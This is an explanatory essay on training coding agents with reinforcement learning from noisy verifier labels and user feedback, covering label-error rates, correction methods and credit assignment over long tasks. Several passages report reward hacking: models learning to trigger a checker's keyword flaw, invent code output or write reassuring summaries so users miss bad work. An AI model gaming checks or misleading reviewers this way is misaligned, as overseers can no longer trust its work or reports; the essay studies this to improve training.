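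Majority voting works similarly for pass or fail marks. If a judge gives the wrong mark 20% of the time, and its errors are independent across runs, the majority of five runs will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But a test that expects a function called "get_annotation" will reject every other name, however many times it runs.

A second verifier can help if it doesn't share the first one's faults. TinyV can recognise that 12/36 equals 1/3 because it doesn't rely on the first verifier's rules. But two language models may be too similar for this to work. The Qwen Team had two of its models score web pages from screenshots and code. The two judges ranked eight coding models almost identically, and their rankings broadly matched people's. In individual comparisons between pages, however, their judgments matched people's only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties may explain some of that disagreement,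 but agreement between two judges doesn't guarantee that either is right about a particular piece of work.

Running the *agent* many times gives a different kind of clue, because a task that a strong model fails every time may be unsolvable. OpenAI chose which problems to audit in roughly this way, and the Qwen Team found that unsolved tasks were much more likely to have poor instructions or tests. Repeated runs don't give a similar warning when a test is too lenient. If all four attempts at the billing exercise charge customers twice and pass, the task just looks easy.

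Companies are therefore more likely to find good work that a verifier rejected than bad work that it accepted. To find the bad work, someone has to read the code, run different tests or see what happens when people use it.

User feedback has random errors too. A program may misread a reply, or a user may complain because they are having a bad day. The company can't get a second first reaction from the same person to the same work, but it can compare reactions from many users with similar jobs, and the random errors will mostly average out. Collecting more reactions won't correct errors that users share. If nobody reviewing a migration can see that retries will charge customers twice, extra approvals give the company no more information about that fault.

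### What the user knows

However, users know what they wanted, including requirements that nobody wrote down for a verifier to check. In the Qwen Team's conversations, one user explained that they had meant the button text in a popup, not the button on the list. Another asked why the assistant had ignored a method they had written for the job. A third told it to stop editing code because they were still discussing the approach. A developer could write tests for the first two, but wouldn't think to do so until the agent had made the mistake.

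Users can also object to work they didn't ask for. In a made-up example from the team's labelling instructions, a user wants a dark mode, and the assistant restructures all the page's components to add one. The dark mode might work and pass every test, but the user still has to review or undo the other changes.

This kind of knowledge makes specific complaints more valuable than general approval. When someone says which button they meant, they are describing their own intention, and it's hard to see how a test could prove them wrong. But saying that the code looks fine is a prediction about how it will behave, and the prediction may be wrong. In the billing job, we should trust the reviewer about whether refunds belonged in the migration, but a test would be a better way to learn what happens when the payment service times out.

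## How much label error can reinforcement learning withstand?

Users and verifiers both mislabel some work, so a company training an agent needs to know how many wrong labels the training can tolerate. It can tolerate surprisingly many if the errors are random, but a few can be enough to ruin the training if the errors depend on the task or on what the agent does.

### Random errors shrink the signal

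Suppose a label marks bad work as good with probability α, the false positive rate, and good work as bad with probability β, the false negative rate. Suppose also that both rates are the same for every task and every attempt. If the true reward r is 1 for good work and 0 for bad work, the average recorded reward is

average recorded reward = α + J × r, where J = 1 − α − β

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the difference between how often good work gets the reward and how often bad work does. A perfect label has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. A negative J means bad work gets the reward more often than good work does.

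With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, good work gets the reward 70% of the time and bad work 20% of the time, so J is 0.5. A policy gradient update weights each attempt's direction by its reward, so on average

noisy gradient = J × true gradient + α × average direction

The average direction is zero, which is also why subtracting a constant baseline doesn't bias the update. The average update is therefore J × the true gradient, which points the right way but is half as long.

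Half the signal needs more than twice the data, however. Suppose one way of writing the billing job's retry code succeeds 55% of the time and another succeeds 45% of the time. The noisy labels would show 47.5% and 42.5%, a gap of 5 points instead of 10. The labels vary about as much as before, and the number of attempts needed to detect a gap grows with the square of how small it is. The company therefore needs about four times as many attempts. In general, it has to multiply its data by

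(variance of recorded rewards / variance of true rewards) / J²

Labels with the same J can therefore impair learning to very different degrees, depending on how often the agent succeeds. All three kinds of label below have a J of 0.5.

| Errors | Extra data if 5% of attempts are good | If 50% are good | If 95% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% false positives, 30% false negatives | 15 times | 4 times | 18 times |
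| 50% false negatives only | 2 times | 3 times | 21 times |
| 50% false positives only | 21 times | 3 times | 2 times |

On hard tasks, false positives do more damage than false negatives. If 50 of 1,000 attempts are good, labels with a 50% false negative rate reward 25 good attempts and no bad ones. With a 50% false positive rate instead, they reward all 50 good attempts but also 475 bad ones.

The same formula applies when a company treats silence as success. In the earlier example, users complained about 40% of bad work, and the company counted everything else as a success. If nobody complains about good work, then α is 0.6, β is 0 and J is 0.4. With a true success rate of 70%, the company would need about three times as much data as it would with perfect labels. So counting silence as success can badly inflate the measured success rate and still train the agent in the right direction,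 provided users keep complaining about 40% of bad work. If the agent learns to explain its work so confidently that users notice only 20% of its bad work, J falls to 0.2.

### What happens below zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to training with groups of attempts. Because group normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, the average advantage of good attempts exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ. When half the attempts are good, the gap is 2 with perfect labels and about 1 with the 20% and 30% error rates. They then treated each task as a choice among a few kinds of solution, some good and some bad, and followed the share of bad attempts, p. In the simplest case, with one solution of each kind,

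rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. J is the only term that can change sign. If it is positive, bad attempts die out, and if it is negative, they take over. At zero, the model drifts. Learning is also slow when p is close to 0 or 1, because a group with almost no good attempts, or almost no bad ones, offers little to compare.

Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, random errors affect how fast a model learns but not what it eventually learns. They estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps, not four times as many. Their estimate assumes that each step uses enough attempts for random variation to average out, so twice as many half-length steps cover the same distance. But those steps also add more noise, and making the result equally precise takes four times the data.

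To test the theory, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They treated the test results as correct labels and flipped some at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first try. The table gives its average score over five runs after two passes through the training problems.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
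|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The reversal when J falls below zero is clear. A J of −0.1 is only slightly worse than a coin toss, but it destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that longer answers may also have contributed. A model may write longer answers as it gets worse, and their software gave no reward to answers over the length limit, which would push J down further.

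False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The paper says this fits its theory, but the theory seems to predict the opposite late in training, when any false negatives slow the decline in errors. A simpler explanation is that the model was failing most of the problems. With 13% of attempts good and a J of 0.3, the formula above implies that training needs about 4 times as much data as with error-free labels if the only errors are false negatives, and 19 times as much if they are all false positives.

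The experiment provides weaker evidence about where training ends up, because all the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when every noisy run was still behind the clean one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that noisy runs can catch up. On arithmetic problems, models trained on labels with moderate random errors eventually did about as well as models trained on perfect labels.

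Many trainers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Training then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the effect of the reward but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the model ends up making more bad attempts however long it trains. Rad and colleagues derive this result, but they turned the penalty off for their experiment.

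*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and finds large differences between training setups. For example, El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time with the penalty, and random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They also left out clipping, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

The same number of random errors can do more or less harm depending on where they fall. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping all the labels in up to 15% of groups reduced performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual labels reduced it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Group normalisation probably explains the difference. If all four attempts at the billing exercise are correct, the group should have no effect on training. Flipping all four labels gives four zeros, which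 still have no effect. Flipping one gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the mislabelled attempt gets an advantage of −1.73, as if it had failed. With groups of eight and a 10% error rate, this happens in 57% of the groups in which every attempt is correct.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results for 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates in unit-test rewards. The best average score during training was 0.892 when both rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30% and 0.781 when both were 50%. But nearly every combination had a single run, and each score is the highest of about 26 checks, which inflates the scores of erratic runs. Raising the false positive rate from 5% to 15% even seemed to help slightly. The results are consistent with training tolerating moderate random errors, but, as the paper notes, they can't show whether false positives or false negatives are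 worse.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a company knows α and β, it can try to undo the errors. Cai and colleagues propose two ways. Their backward correction replaces each recorded reward r̃ with

(r̃ − α) / (1 − α − β)

With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 1.6 for a pass and (0 − 0.2) / 0.5 = −0.4 for a fail. Good work passes 70% of the time, so its average reward is 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1. Bad work passes 20% of the time, so its average is 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. Both averages equal the true rewards. But the correction divides by J, which is 0.5 here, and a smaller J magnifies both the noise and any mistake in the estimated error rates. When Cai and colleagues tested the correction with deliberately wrong estimates, it did worse when they overestimated the error rates.

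The forward correction requires only the false negative rate, β. It multiplies the direction for each passing attempt by β and for each failing attempt by β − 1, or 0.3 and −0.7 here. The multiplier averages 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 for good work and 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.5 for bad work. The difference is again J, so the average update points in the right direction without division by a small number.

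Neither correction has any effect if the trainer applies it before ordinary group normalisation. Take the rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0. The backward correction turns them into 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 and −0.4, with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.866. The advantages are (1.6 − 1.1) / 0.866 = +0.58 and (−0.4 − 1.1) / 0.866 = −1.73, the same as without the correction. Subtracting the mean removes any constant the correction added, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant it multiplied by. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the usual normalisation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average of the *other* attempts in the group and divide by a scale that doesn't depend on the current group. For the forward correction, they use the weights as they are.

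Random errors don't change the direction of the average update, so it's less obvious why the corrections should help. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect as essentially a change in learning rate. Cai and colleagues argue that the added constant matters in practice because batches are finite and because the constant affects clipping and the KL penalty.

They tested the forward correction on four small models, using TinyV's rechecks of a rule-based maths checker to estimate β. The correction raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with the uncorrected checker. Without the correction, accepting answers that the checker had rejected but TinyV judged correct gave lower accuracy than the original checker for three of the four models. So how the trainer uses TinyV's rechecks may matter a good deal.

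In a harder test, the errors depended on the format of the answer. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, well above zero. But uncorrected training reduced one model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The drop is evidence against the idea that a positive J guarantees progress.

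A company could estimate β for user feedback by having someone recheck a random sample of the work that drew complaints and another of the work that didn't. The second sample would also let it estimate α, which it needs for the backward correction. Both estimates would be averages over all the company's tasks, and the rates for particular kinds of task could differ widely from them.

### When the answer key is wrong

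*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) challenges the claim that models can learn from bad labels. Shao and colleagues had reported that a model trained only on incorrect answers to maths problems came within 5% of the accuracy it reached with correct ones. The supposedly incorrect answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of these answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker hadn't recognised a correct answer written in a different form.

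Using GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and some manual review, they removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems with wrong answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these wrong answers, which it had produced itself. Compared with the same model trained on correct answers, its accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and 10.0% and 8.5% lower on problems from two competitions. If the filter missed some correct answers, as the 8 out of 20 suggests it may have, the true loss of accuracy would be greater.

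With a wholly wrong answer key, every correct answer fails, so β is 1 and J is −α. In theory, the model should get steadily worse. In practice, it did about as well as, or somewhat worse than, a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. Presumably training on a wrong key still teaches the model to use the box, because an answer outside it can't match anything. But when given several attempts at each problem, the model solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than before training. It had become more consistent and less likely to find the right answer by chance.

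Zhu and Kang found no safe level of label error. The damage grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when one in ten was wrong to 9.8% when all were.

They also tried five modified training algorithms with half the answers wrong, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which they gave the true error rate. None beat the standard algorithm by more than 2% on every benchmark, and all ended 3.1% to 7.3% below training on correct data. That makes sense for the forward correction, because it treats every attempt as equally likely to have a wrong label. Here, half the problems had the wrong answer, and the trainer can't work out which ones from the overall error rate.

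Their most realistic test used mistakes people had made. BIRD is a collection of questions about databases, each paired with a query in the database language SQL that is meant to answer it. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples by hand and had to correct 372 of them, or 62%. They trained five models, with between 32 and 685 billion parameters, once on the original examples and once on the corrected ones, and tested them on questions that others had independently corrected. Training on the original labels led to 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy. The forward correction didn't help consistently, and it made one model significantly worse.

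These are large losses, though 62% is also a very high error rate. The study gives good reason to doubt the claim that labels hardly matter, as well as the experiment by Shao and colleagues. It doesn't refute the results with random errors, but Zhu and Kang object that real checkers don't make errors at random.

### Some models tolerate more than others

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that tolerance for wrong labels also depends on the model and the subject. They replaced between 0% and 90% of the correct answers with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. With up to 30% wrong labels, most of the seven combinations of model and subject did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph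 puzzles, got worse once half the labels were wrong.

This looks more optimistic than Zhu and Kang's result for a Qwen maths model, partly because the two results use different standards. A model can keep improving on its starting point and still end several points below where clean labels would have taken it. Zhu and Kang measured that shortfall, which was also fairly small in their data when 10% to 30% of the labels were wrong.

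Rahman and colleagues think the difference between model families comes from earlier training. Llama's reward on the training problems rose almost equally fast whatever share of the answers was wrong, which suggests it was memorising the answers. Its reasoning often didn't support its answer, even when the answer was correct. When they trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning, it improved even with 70% wrong labels. They ran this experiment only on mathematics, and they used a language model to judge whether the reasoning supported the answers.

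### Random errors and consistent ones

The disagreement makes more sense if we look at what the wrong labels rewarded. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the maths questions they used to train Qwen2.5-7B. For those questions, J was −1. For the other 60% it was 1, which makes an average of 0.2. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But a reversed question rewards *any* wrong answer. There are many ways to be wrong, so the bad lessons probably interfered with one another, while the correct answers all drew on the same skills. (A Llama model collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed, so this doesn't always work.)

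Zhu and Kang rewarded the model for one particular wrong answer to each question, a mistake the model itself had made before training. The model matched these answers easily, and its average training reward was 149% higher than with the correct answers. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "active" wrong labels, which the model can produce in its own attempts, and "inactive" ones, which it can't. If no attempt matches an inactive label, every attempt gets zero reward, so the model learns nothing from the task but isn't harmed by it.

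But this can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as answers, which a model should rarely match. Training on these left the model 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than it was before training. The few matches may have rewarded guessing, but Zhu and Kang don't establish the cause.

Egashira and colleagues tested consistent errors more directly. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, and added faults to an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, training was slower but reached a similar level, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were only close, the models learned to produce such answers. After about 50 steps, almost every attempt passed and the models stopped improving.

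Gupta and Joshi also made the checker accept any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and otherwise reasoned mostly correctly, but they stopped improving too early. Their final accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the models learned to write Python code they couldn't run and then make up its output.

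Measuring J at the start of training would not have revealed this problem. Few answers contained "python" at first, so the false positive rate was very low and J was close to 1. J fell later because the model changed. Random errors stay at the same rate whatever the model does, but reinforcement learning can teach a model to trigger a consistent error more often. Egashira and colleagues found cases where a checker with a lower error rate led to collapse, while one with a higher rate led only to a plateau.

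Cai and colleagues explain this mathematically. The basic result assumes that, among attempts of the same quality, errors are unrelated to what the attempt contains. If they are related, the update gains an extra term, the covariance between the error and the direction of the update. So if the bad attempts that pass share a feature, training makes that feature more common.

### A good average with some tasks going backwards

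Errors can also be consistent within one type of task. Suppose 90% of an agent's jobs are ordinary, and on these users approve 90% of the good work and 30% of the bad, so J is 0.6. The other 10% are jobs like the billing migration, in which the reviewer can't see the worst faults. Careful attempts at these jobs take longer and involve more questions, so users approve 50% of them. Users approve 70% of the quick attempts, which look finished but charge some customers twice. For these jobs, J is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2.

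The average is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.52. A company that measured only this average would conclude that its labels were noisy but usable. That would be true for 90% of jobs, but on the other 10%, the billing jobs, the feedback would on average push the agent towards the double charge. If half the attempts at each type of job are good to begin with, and the agent learns each type separately, overall success could rise from 50% to 90% while success on the billing jobs falls to zero. Collecting more feedback would make this outcome more likely.

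Skills an agent learns on one type of job can carry over to others. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, skills the model learned from the correctly labelled questions also worked on the reversed ones. Training on the ordinary jobs could likewise help with billing if it rewarded careful work in general. But if checking for repeated charges makes a difference only in billing jobs, the agent won't learn to do it from the other 90%.

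Users' reactions contain both kinds of error. A user who approves everything only adds random noise, as long as the agent can't influence which users it gets. That user has an α of 1, a β of 0 and a J of 0, so the approvals waste data but don't change the average direction of the updates. Errors that users share are more dangerous, because an agent can learn to leave faults where nobody looks or to write a reassuring summary, much as the arithmetic models learned to write "python".

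That is an inference, because the experiments above all used prepared tasks. Researchers need to know the right labels to count the wrong ones, so they chose mathematics, short programs, database queries and puzzles. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most tasks took a single response. We don't know how J varies across the jobs people give a deployed agent, or how quickly it changes as the agent trains.

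A company can at least measure J separately for the types of job it worries about. Suppose its experts check 100 billing migrations, find 50 good and 50 bad, and compare these results with the users' reactions. With the approval rates above, the company would estimate J at −0.2, with a margin of about 0.19 either way, which is barely enough to conclude that users approve bad migrations more often than good ones. If it picked jobs at random, it would have to check about 1,000 to get 100 billing migrations. It would also have to think of measuring billing migrations separately, and repeat the measurement as the agent changed.

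## Why are long tasks harder to learn from?

The agent took about 137 actions in the billing job, and only one of them, writing the retry code without a check for repeated charges, made customers pay twice. Suppose the company traces the complaints to this job and correctly records it as a failure. That label doesn't show which action needs to change, so basic training makes the sound actions less likely too.

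This credit assignment problem affects successful attempts too. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out that a shared score encourages the useless steps in a successful attempt along with the useful ones. If the agent reads the same file three times and the job goes well, it becomes more likely to read files three times.

Over many attempts, the undeserved praise and blame largely cancel out. An agent that starts by reading the billing module will do so both when it succeeds and when it fails, so the praise and blame for that step balance. But longer tasks need more attempts for this to happen.

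### How the noise grows

Suppose an agent makes a series of yes-or-no choices, saying yes to each with probability 0.5, and only the choice of whether to include the check for repeated charges affects the result. The reward is 1 with the check and 0 without it, so with a baseline of 0.5, the advantage is +0.5 or −0.5.

For a choice like this, the direction that makes the chosen option more likely is +0.5 for yes and −0.5 for no, and the update is that direction multiplied by the advantage. For the check, the update is 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 if the agent includes it and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.25 if it doesn't, so every attempt pushes the agent towards including it. With T choices in total, each of the other T − 1 gets +0.25 or −0.25 at random. These updates average zero, but each has a variance of 0.0625, so the total variance is (T − 1) × 0.0625.

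| Actions sharing the reward | Variance of the update from one attempt | Size of the noise relative to the useful push | Attempts needed to reduce the noise to half the useful push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | 1 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 3 times | 36 |
| 45, about one session | 2.75 | 6.6 times | 176 |
| 137, about the whole billing job | 8.5 | 11.7 times | 544 |

Label errors increase the number of attempts needed. If a quarter of the good jobs and a quarter of the bad ones were mislabeled, the useful training signal would halve, and the billing job would need about 2,200 attempts.

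The choices in this example are separate, so noise in one doesn't affect the others. In a language model, the same parameters produce every action, so a random change to how the agent reads files can also change how it writes retry code.

*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives the same pattern more generally. The variance of the update is roughly

number of turns × variance of the reward × variance of one turn's direction

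This approximation assumes that the reward is only weakly related to any single action, and that the directions for different turns are uncorrelated and vary by similar amounts. Real coding sessions don't quite fit these assumptions, since an agent that reads a file will probably edit it next. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. That matches the increase in variance in the example above, although the typical size of the noise grows only about tenfold.

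Agentic ESOpt avoids adding up noise from every turn by not scoring individual actions. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model, runs each on the tasks, and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored well. Each attempt involves one random change to the model, however many actions follow. The method has other sources of noise, though, and a company that used it on live work would have to give its users randomly altered agents.

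### When later mistakes hide an earlier good decision

*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the variance can even grow exponentially with the length of a task, because the same action can lead to different results depending on what the agent does afterwards. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward can't grow this way, since it never exceeds 0.25, but the number of attempts needed to learn from such a reward can still grow exponentially.

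Suppose every other action in the billing job also has to be right, and each has a 98% chance of being right. If the agent includes the check, a job of 45 actions succeeds 41% of the time, and one of 137 actions succeeds 6% of the time. Without the check, both always fail. Every 34 extra actions halve the chance of success, so with 300 actions the company would see one success in about 420 attempts, even if the agent included the check every time. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which makes the decline less steep.

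*The Variance of Thought* (2026) distinguishes finding an important action from measuring how much it helps. In its analysis, finding the action takes a polynomial number of samples, but estimating its value takes a number that grows exponentially with the steps remaining. In the billing job, the agent might include the check on its second or third try, but the company would then need many complete migrations to learn that the check was worth including.

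### The theory of one score per trajectory

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied this problem mathematically. In their model, each action has a reward that depends on the situation. The learner sees each situation and the action it took there, but it sees only the total of the rewards.

The learner can recover the individual rewards by comparing totals. Suppose a job with one code edit and one test run scores 1.2, and a job with one edit and two test runs scores 1.9. The extra test run must be worth 0.7, which leaves 0.5 for the edit. When the rewards are noisy, the learner uses least squares to choose the values whose sums come closest to all the totals.

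Efroni and colleagues then worked out how much reward the learner loses while it is still learning. If it also has to discover how its environment behaves, their practical algorithm has a total regret of at most about

S² × A^1.5 × H^1.5 × √K

where S is the number of possible situations, A the number of possible actions, H the number of steps in a job and K the number of jobs. (This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.) Doubling the length of the jobs multiplies the bound by 2.8. Part of the increase arises because a longer job has more reward to lose. As a share of the maximum reward, the bound grows by a factor of 1.4, so the learner needs about twice as many jobs for the same guarantee.

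So in this model, a single score per job is enough to learn from, and learning from longer jobs is harder but still feasible. The model is a poor match for a coding agent, though. Least squares works because the same situations recur, while a coding agent's situation includes the contents of the repository and everything the agent has done so far, which hardly ever repeat. The score also has to be a sum of separate values for each action. In the billing job, one missing check ruined an otherwise fine migration, and no such sum over the 137 actions describes that well.

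Language agents instead usually learn by policy gradients, which don't require the score to be a sum. Efroni and colleagues note that if good actions are hard to find by chance, the number of attempts this approach needs can grow exponentially with the length of the job. They conjecture that rewarding the learner for exploring would solve this, but leave the proof to later work.

Some training methods for language agents look for situations that repeat across attempts. If several attempts at a household task reach the same closed fridge, the trainer can compare what the agent did next in each one. But finer comparisons base each estimate of an action's value on fewer attempts. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that training can become unstable when a rare action gets too much credit for a lucky success.

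For example, suppose one action succeeded 12 times out of 20 and another succeeded on its only try. Their success rates are 60% and 100%, so training would favour the second. A simple correction is to add four imaginary tries to each action, two of them successful. The rates become 58% and 60%, a much more reasonable comparison. The paper's correction also pulls uncertain estimates towards an average. With a small model, it raised success by 5.2 and 7.3 points on two benchmarks. Where situations rarely repeat, the method may have to use the score for the whole attempt instead.

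### What more traces can't settle

Even unlimited traces may not show whether an action helped. Zhang proves this with a small example, which we can adapt to billing.

Suppose an agent includes the check in half of its migrations, depending on a setting that the trace doesn't record, and every migration succeeds. Perhaps the check was essential where the agent used it and would have been harmless elsewhere, in which case using it at random would succeed more often than never using it. Or perhaps it was unnecessary where the agent used it and would have broken the other migrations. The traces would look identical in both cases, so no one could tell from them whether to encourage the check.

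An experiment could show how a single choice affected the outcome, but someone would have to restore the exact situation before the agent's choice, try both options and let the work continue under the same conditions. Zhang points out that feeding the stored text back into a model isn't enough, because the text doesn't restore the files, databases and other services the agent was using.

### What several sessions add

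The tasks that Richards and colleagues collected from GitHub average about 1.75 sessions, so credit assignment often has to span sessions. In the billing job, the agent wrote the retry code in the first session, and the developer merged the pull request after the third. If the company attaches the complaint about double charges to the session that led to the merge, training will discourage about 45 actions that only resolved a conflict with someone else's changes, and it won't affect the actions that wrote the retry code.

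If the company attaches the complaint to all three sessions, it at least includes the faulty action. It could narrow this down by finding which commit introduced the lines that the eventual fix changed, and matching that commit to a session. This works well for a wrong line of code, but here the fault was a missing check. The fix adds new lines, so someone has to recognise that they belonged in the retry code from the first session.

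Complaints in conversation can also be about much earlier work. *The Verification Horizon* labels each user message as a judgement of the response just before it. But in one of the paper's examples, a user asks to go back to the previous version, which the annotation describes as a request to reverse all of the assistant's optimisations. Another user sends the same command for the third time because the assistant keeps departing from the standard workflow.

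Suppose an agent chooses a bad database design in its first response and builds on it in the next two before the user objects to it. The complaint counts against the third response, but the first, which contains the mistake, may be marked neutral, or even positive if the user replied "go ahead".

A long task may also involve several versions of the model. If Cursor releases one every five hours, about ten versions could pass between sessions two days apart. This can distort comparisons between versions. Suppose the old version leaves a fault in 10% of the jobs it starts and the new one in 4%. On the day of the release, the new version finishes 1,000 jobs, but the old version started 800 of them. On average, 80 of the faults would come from the old version and 8 from the new one. If the company attributes all 88 to the new version because it finished the jobs, it will calculate a fault rate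 of 8.8%, more than twice the real one.

The company could keep each task on the version that started it, but then users with long tasks would wait longer for improvements. If it switches versions partway through a task, it has to record which version took each action, because the correction for stale data depends on the probability that version gave the action.

Users' goals change too. Suppose that, before the second session, the company decides to keep refunds on the old service until its contract runs out. If the agent had already moved them, the developer would ask it to undo the move. This would look like a rejection, even though the agent had done what the developer wanted at the time. A label should therefore reflect whether each action fit the request in force when the agent took it. But the reason for the change may have come up in a meeting that no trace recorded.

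### Credit for one response at a time

If users comment as they go, a company can score individual responses instead of giving the whole conversation one score. The Qwen Team's Span-KTO applies each judgement to a single response, called a span.

With r again standing for how much more likely the response has become since training began, and z for the running average of r, training minimises

loss for a praised span = −λ₊ × σ(β × (r − z))

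loss for a criticised span = −λ₋ × σ(−β × (r − z))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), β sets the strength of the preference, and the two λs set how much praise and criticism count.

The shape of σ limits how far one complaint can push the model. Suppose a criticised response has 3,000 tokens, z is zero and β is 0.01, the value that worked best in the team's tests. Once the average token is about 10% less likely than it was at the start, r is −300 and the push is 18% as strong as it was initially. Ordinary fine-tuning with a negative weight on criticised responses has no such limit.

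All the tokens in a span still get the same push. In the billing job, the reviewer's comment about refunds would affect the first session's roughly 45 actions instead of all 137. By the earlier arithmetic, that would reduce the variance by about two-thirds. But the comment would still discourage the correct work on card charges done in that session, and it wouldn't help with the double charges, which nobody mentioned in the conversation.

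Span-KTO solved 59.8% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates every response equally. On Aone-bench, an internal software engineering benchmark, it solved 28.1%, compared with 14.8%. Span-KTO also did better on the other three benchmarks. On one of these, OctoBench, which tests whether agents follow instructions about how to work in a repository, it scored 67.4%, but a much simpler method scored 67.0%.

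That simpler method changes only how strongly the model imitates each response. It gives praised responses a weight of 1.2, neutral ones 1.0 and criticised ones 0.8. The team also tried other weights for the criticised responses and averaged the results over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Weight of criticised responses | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
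| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |

Discarding the criticised responses therefore lowered the score by 4.6 points. Removing whole conversations that had failed or been abandoned didn't help significantly. The team attributes the drop to the loss of useful material in the criticised responses, which makes sense if most of the actions in them were sound. It's harder to explain why giving them a weight of 0.5 did worse than discarding them, so small differences in this table may not mean much.

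Yet Span-KTO worked best when criticism was given full weight, with λ₋ at 1.0 rather than 0.6 or 0.3. Criticised responses seem useful as examples of what to avoid, provided training limits how far it pushes the model away from them.

The team also had an agent score the models' behaviour on SWE-bench Verified. On tasks the models failed to solve, the Span-KTO model scored 34.5% better for efficiency and 26.5% better for communication than the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning. But the two models may have failed different tasks, which could explain part of the difference.

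All of this training was done offline on stored conversations, so users didn't react to new versions of the model as it learned. The comparison also used the best checkpoint from each method, which can favor the method whose scores vary most. The benchmarks used prepared tasks, so the results show that users' reactions can improve a model's coding, but not that users were happier with the trained model.

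### Credit through the parts of a verifier

To assign credit *within* a response, a trainer needs to know which part of the work went wrong. On prepared tasks, the verifier often already contains that information. For example, a verifier for a shopping task might check the product, size, colour and price, then combine the results into one score, but ordinary training uses only that score.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, use the separate checks as well. Their method has four steps:

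1. Developers split the verifier into its checks and write a function that combines them. They accept the split only if it reproduces the original score, both on ordinary attempts and on deliberately altered ones.
2. A program links checks to actions using the logs. An action gets a link if it changed something the check reads, revealed evidence for it, committed the final result or broke a rule.
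3. The program looks for a small set of checks that explains the result. In a better-than-average attempt, these are checks whose removal would lower the score. In a worse one, they are checks whose repair would raise it. The program changes only the recorded answers to the checks, so it doesn't have to run the task again.
4. The trainer divides the credit for those checks among the linked actions and adds it to the usual advantage, within a limit. If there is no reliable link, the action keeps its usual advantage.

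In symbols, the advantage of an action is

A_final = A_base + λ × clip(A_VICT, −c, c)

where A_base is the usual advantage for the whole attempt, A_VICT is the extra credit, and λ and c limit its influence.

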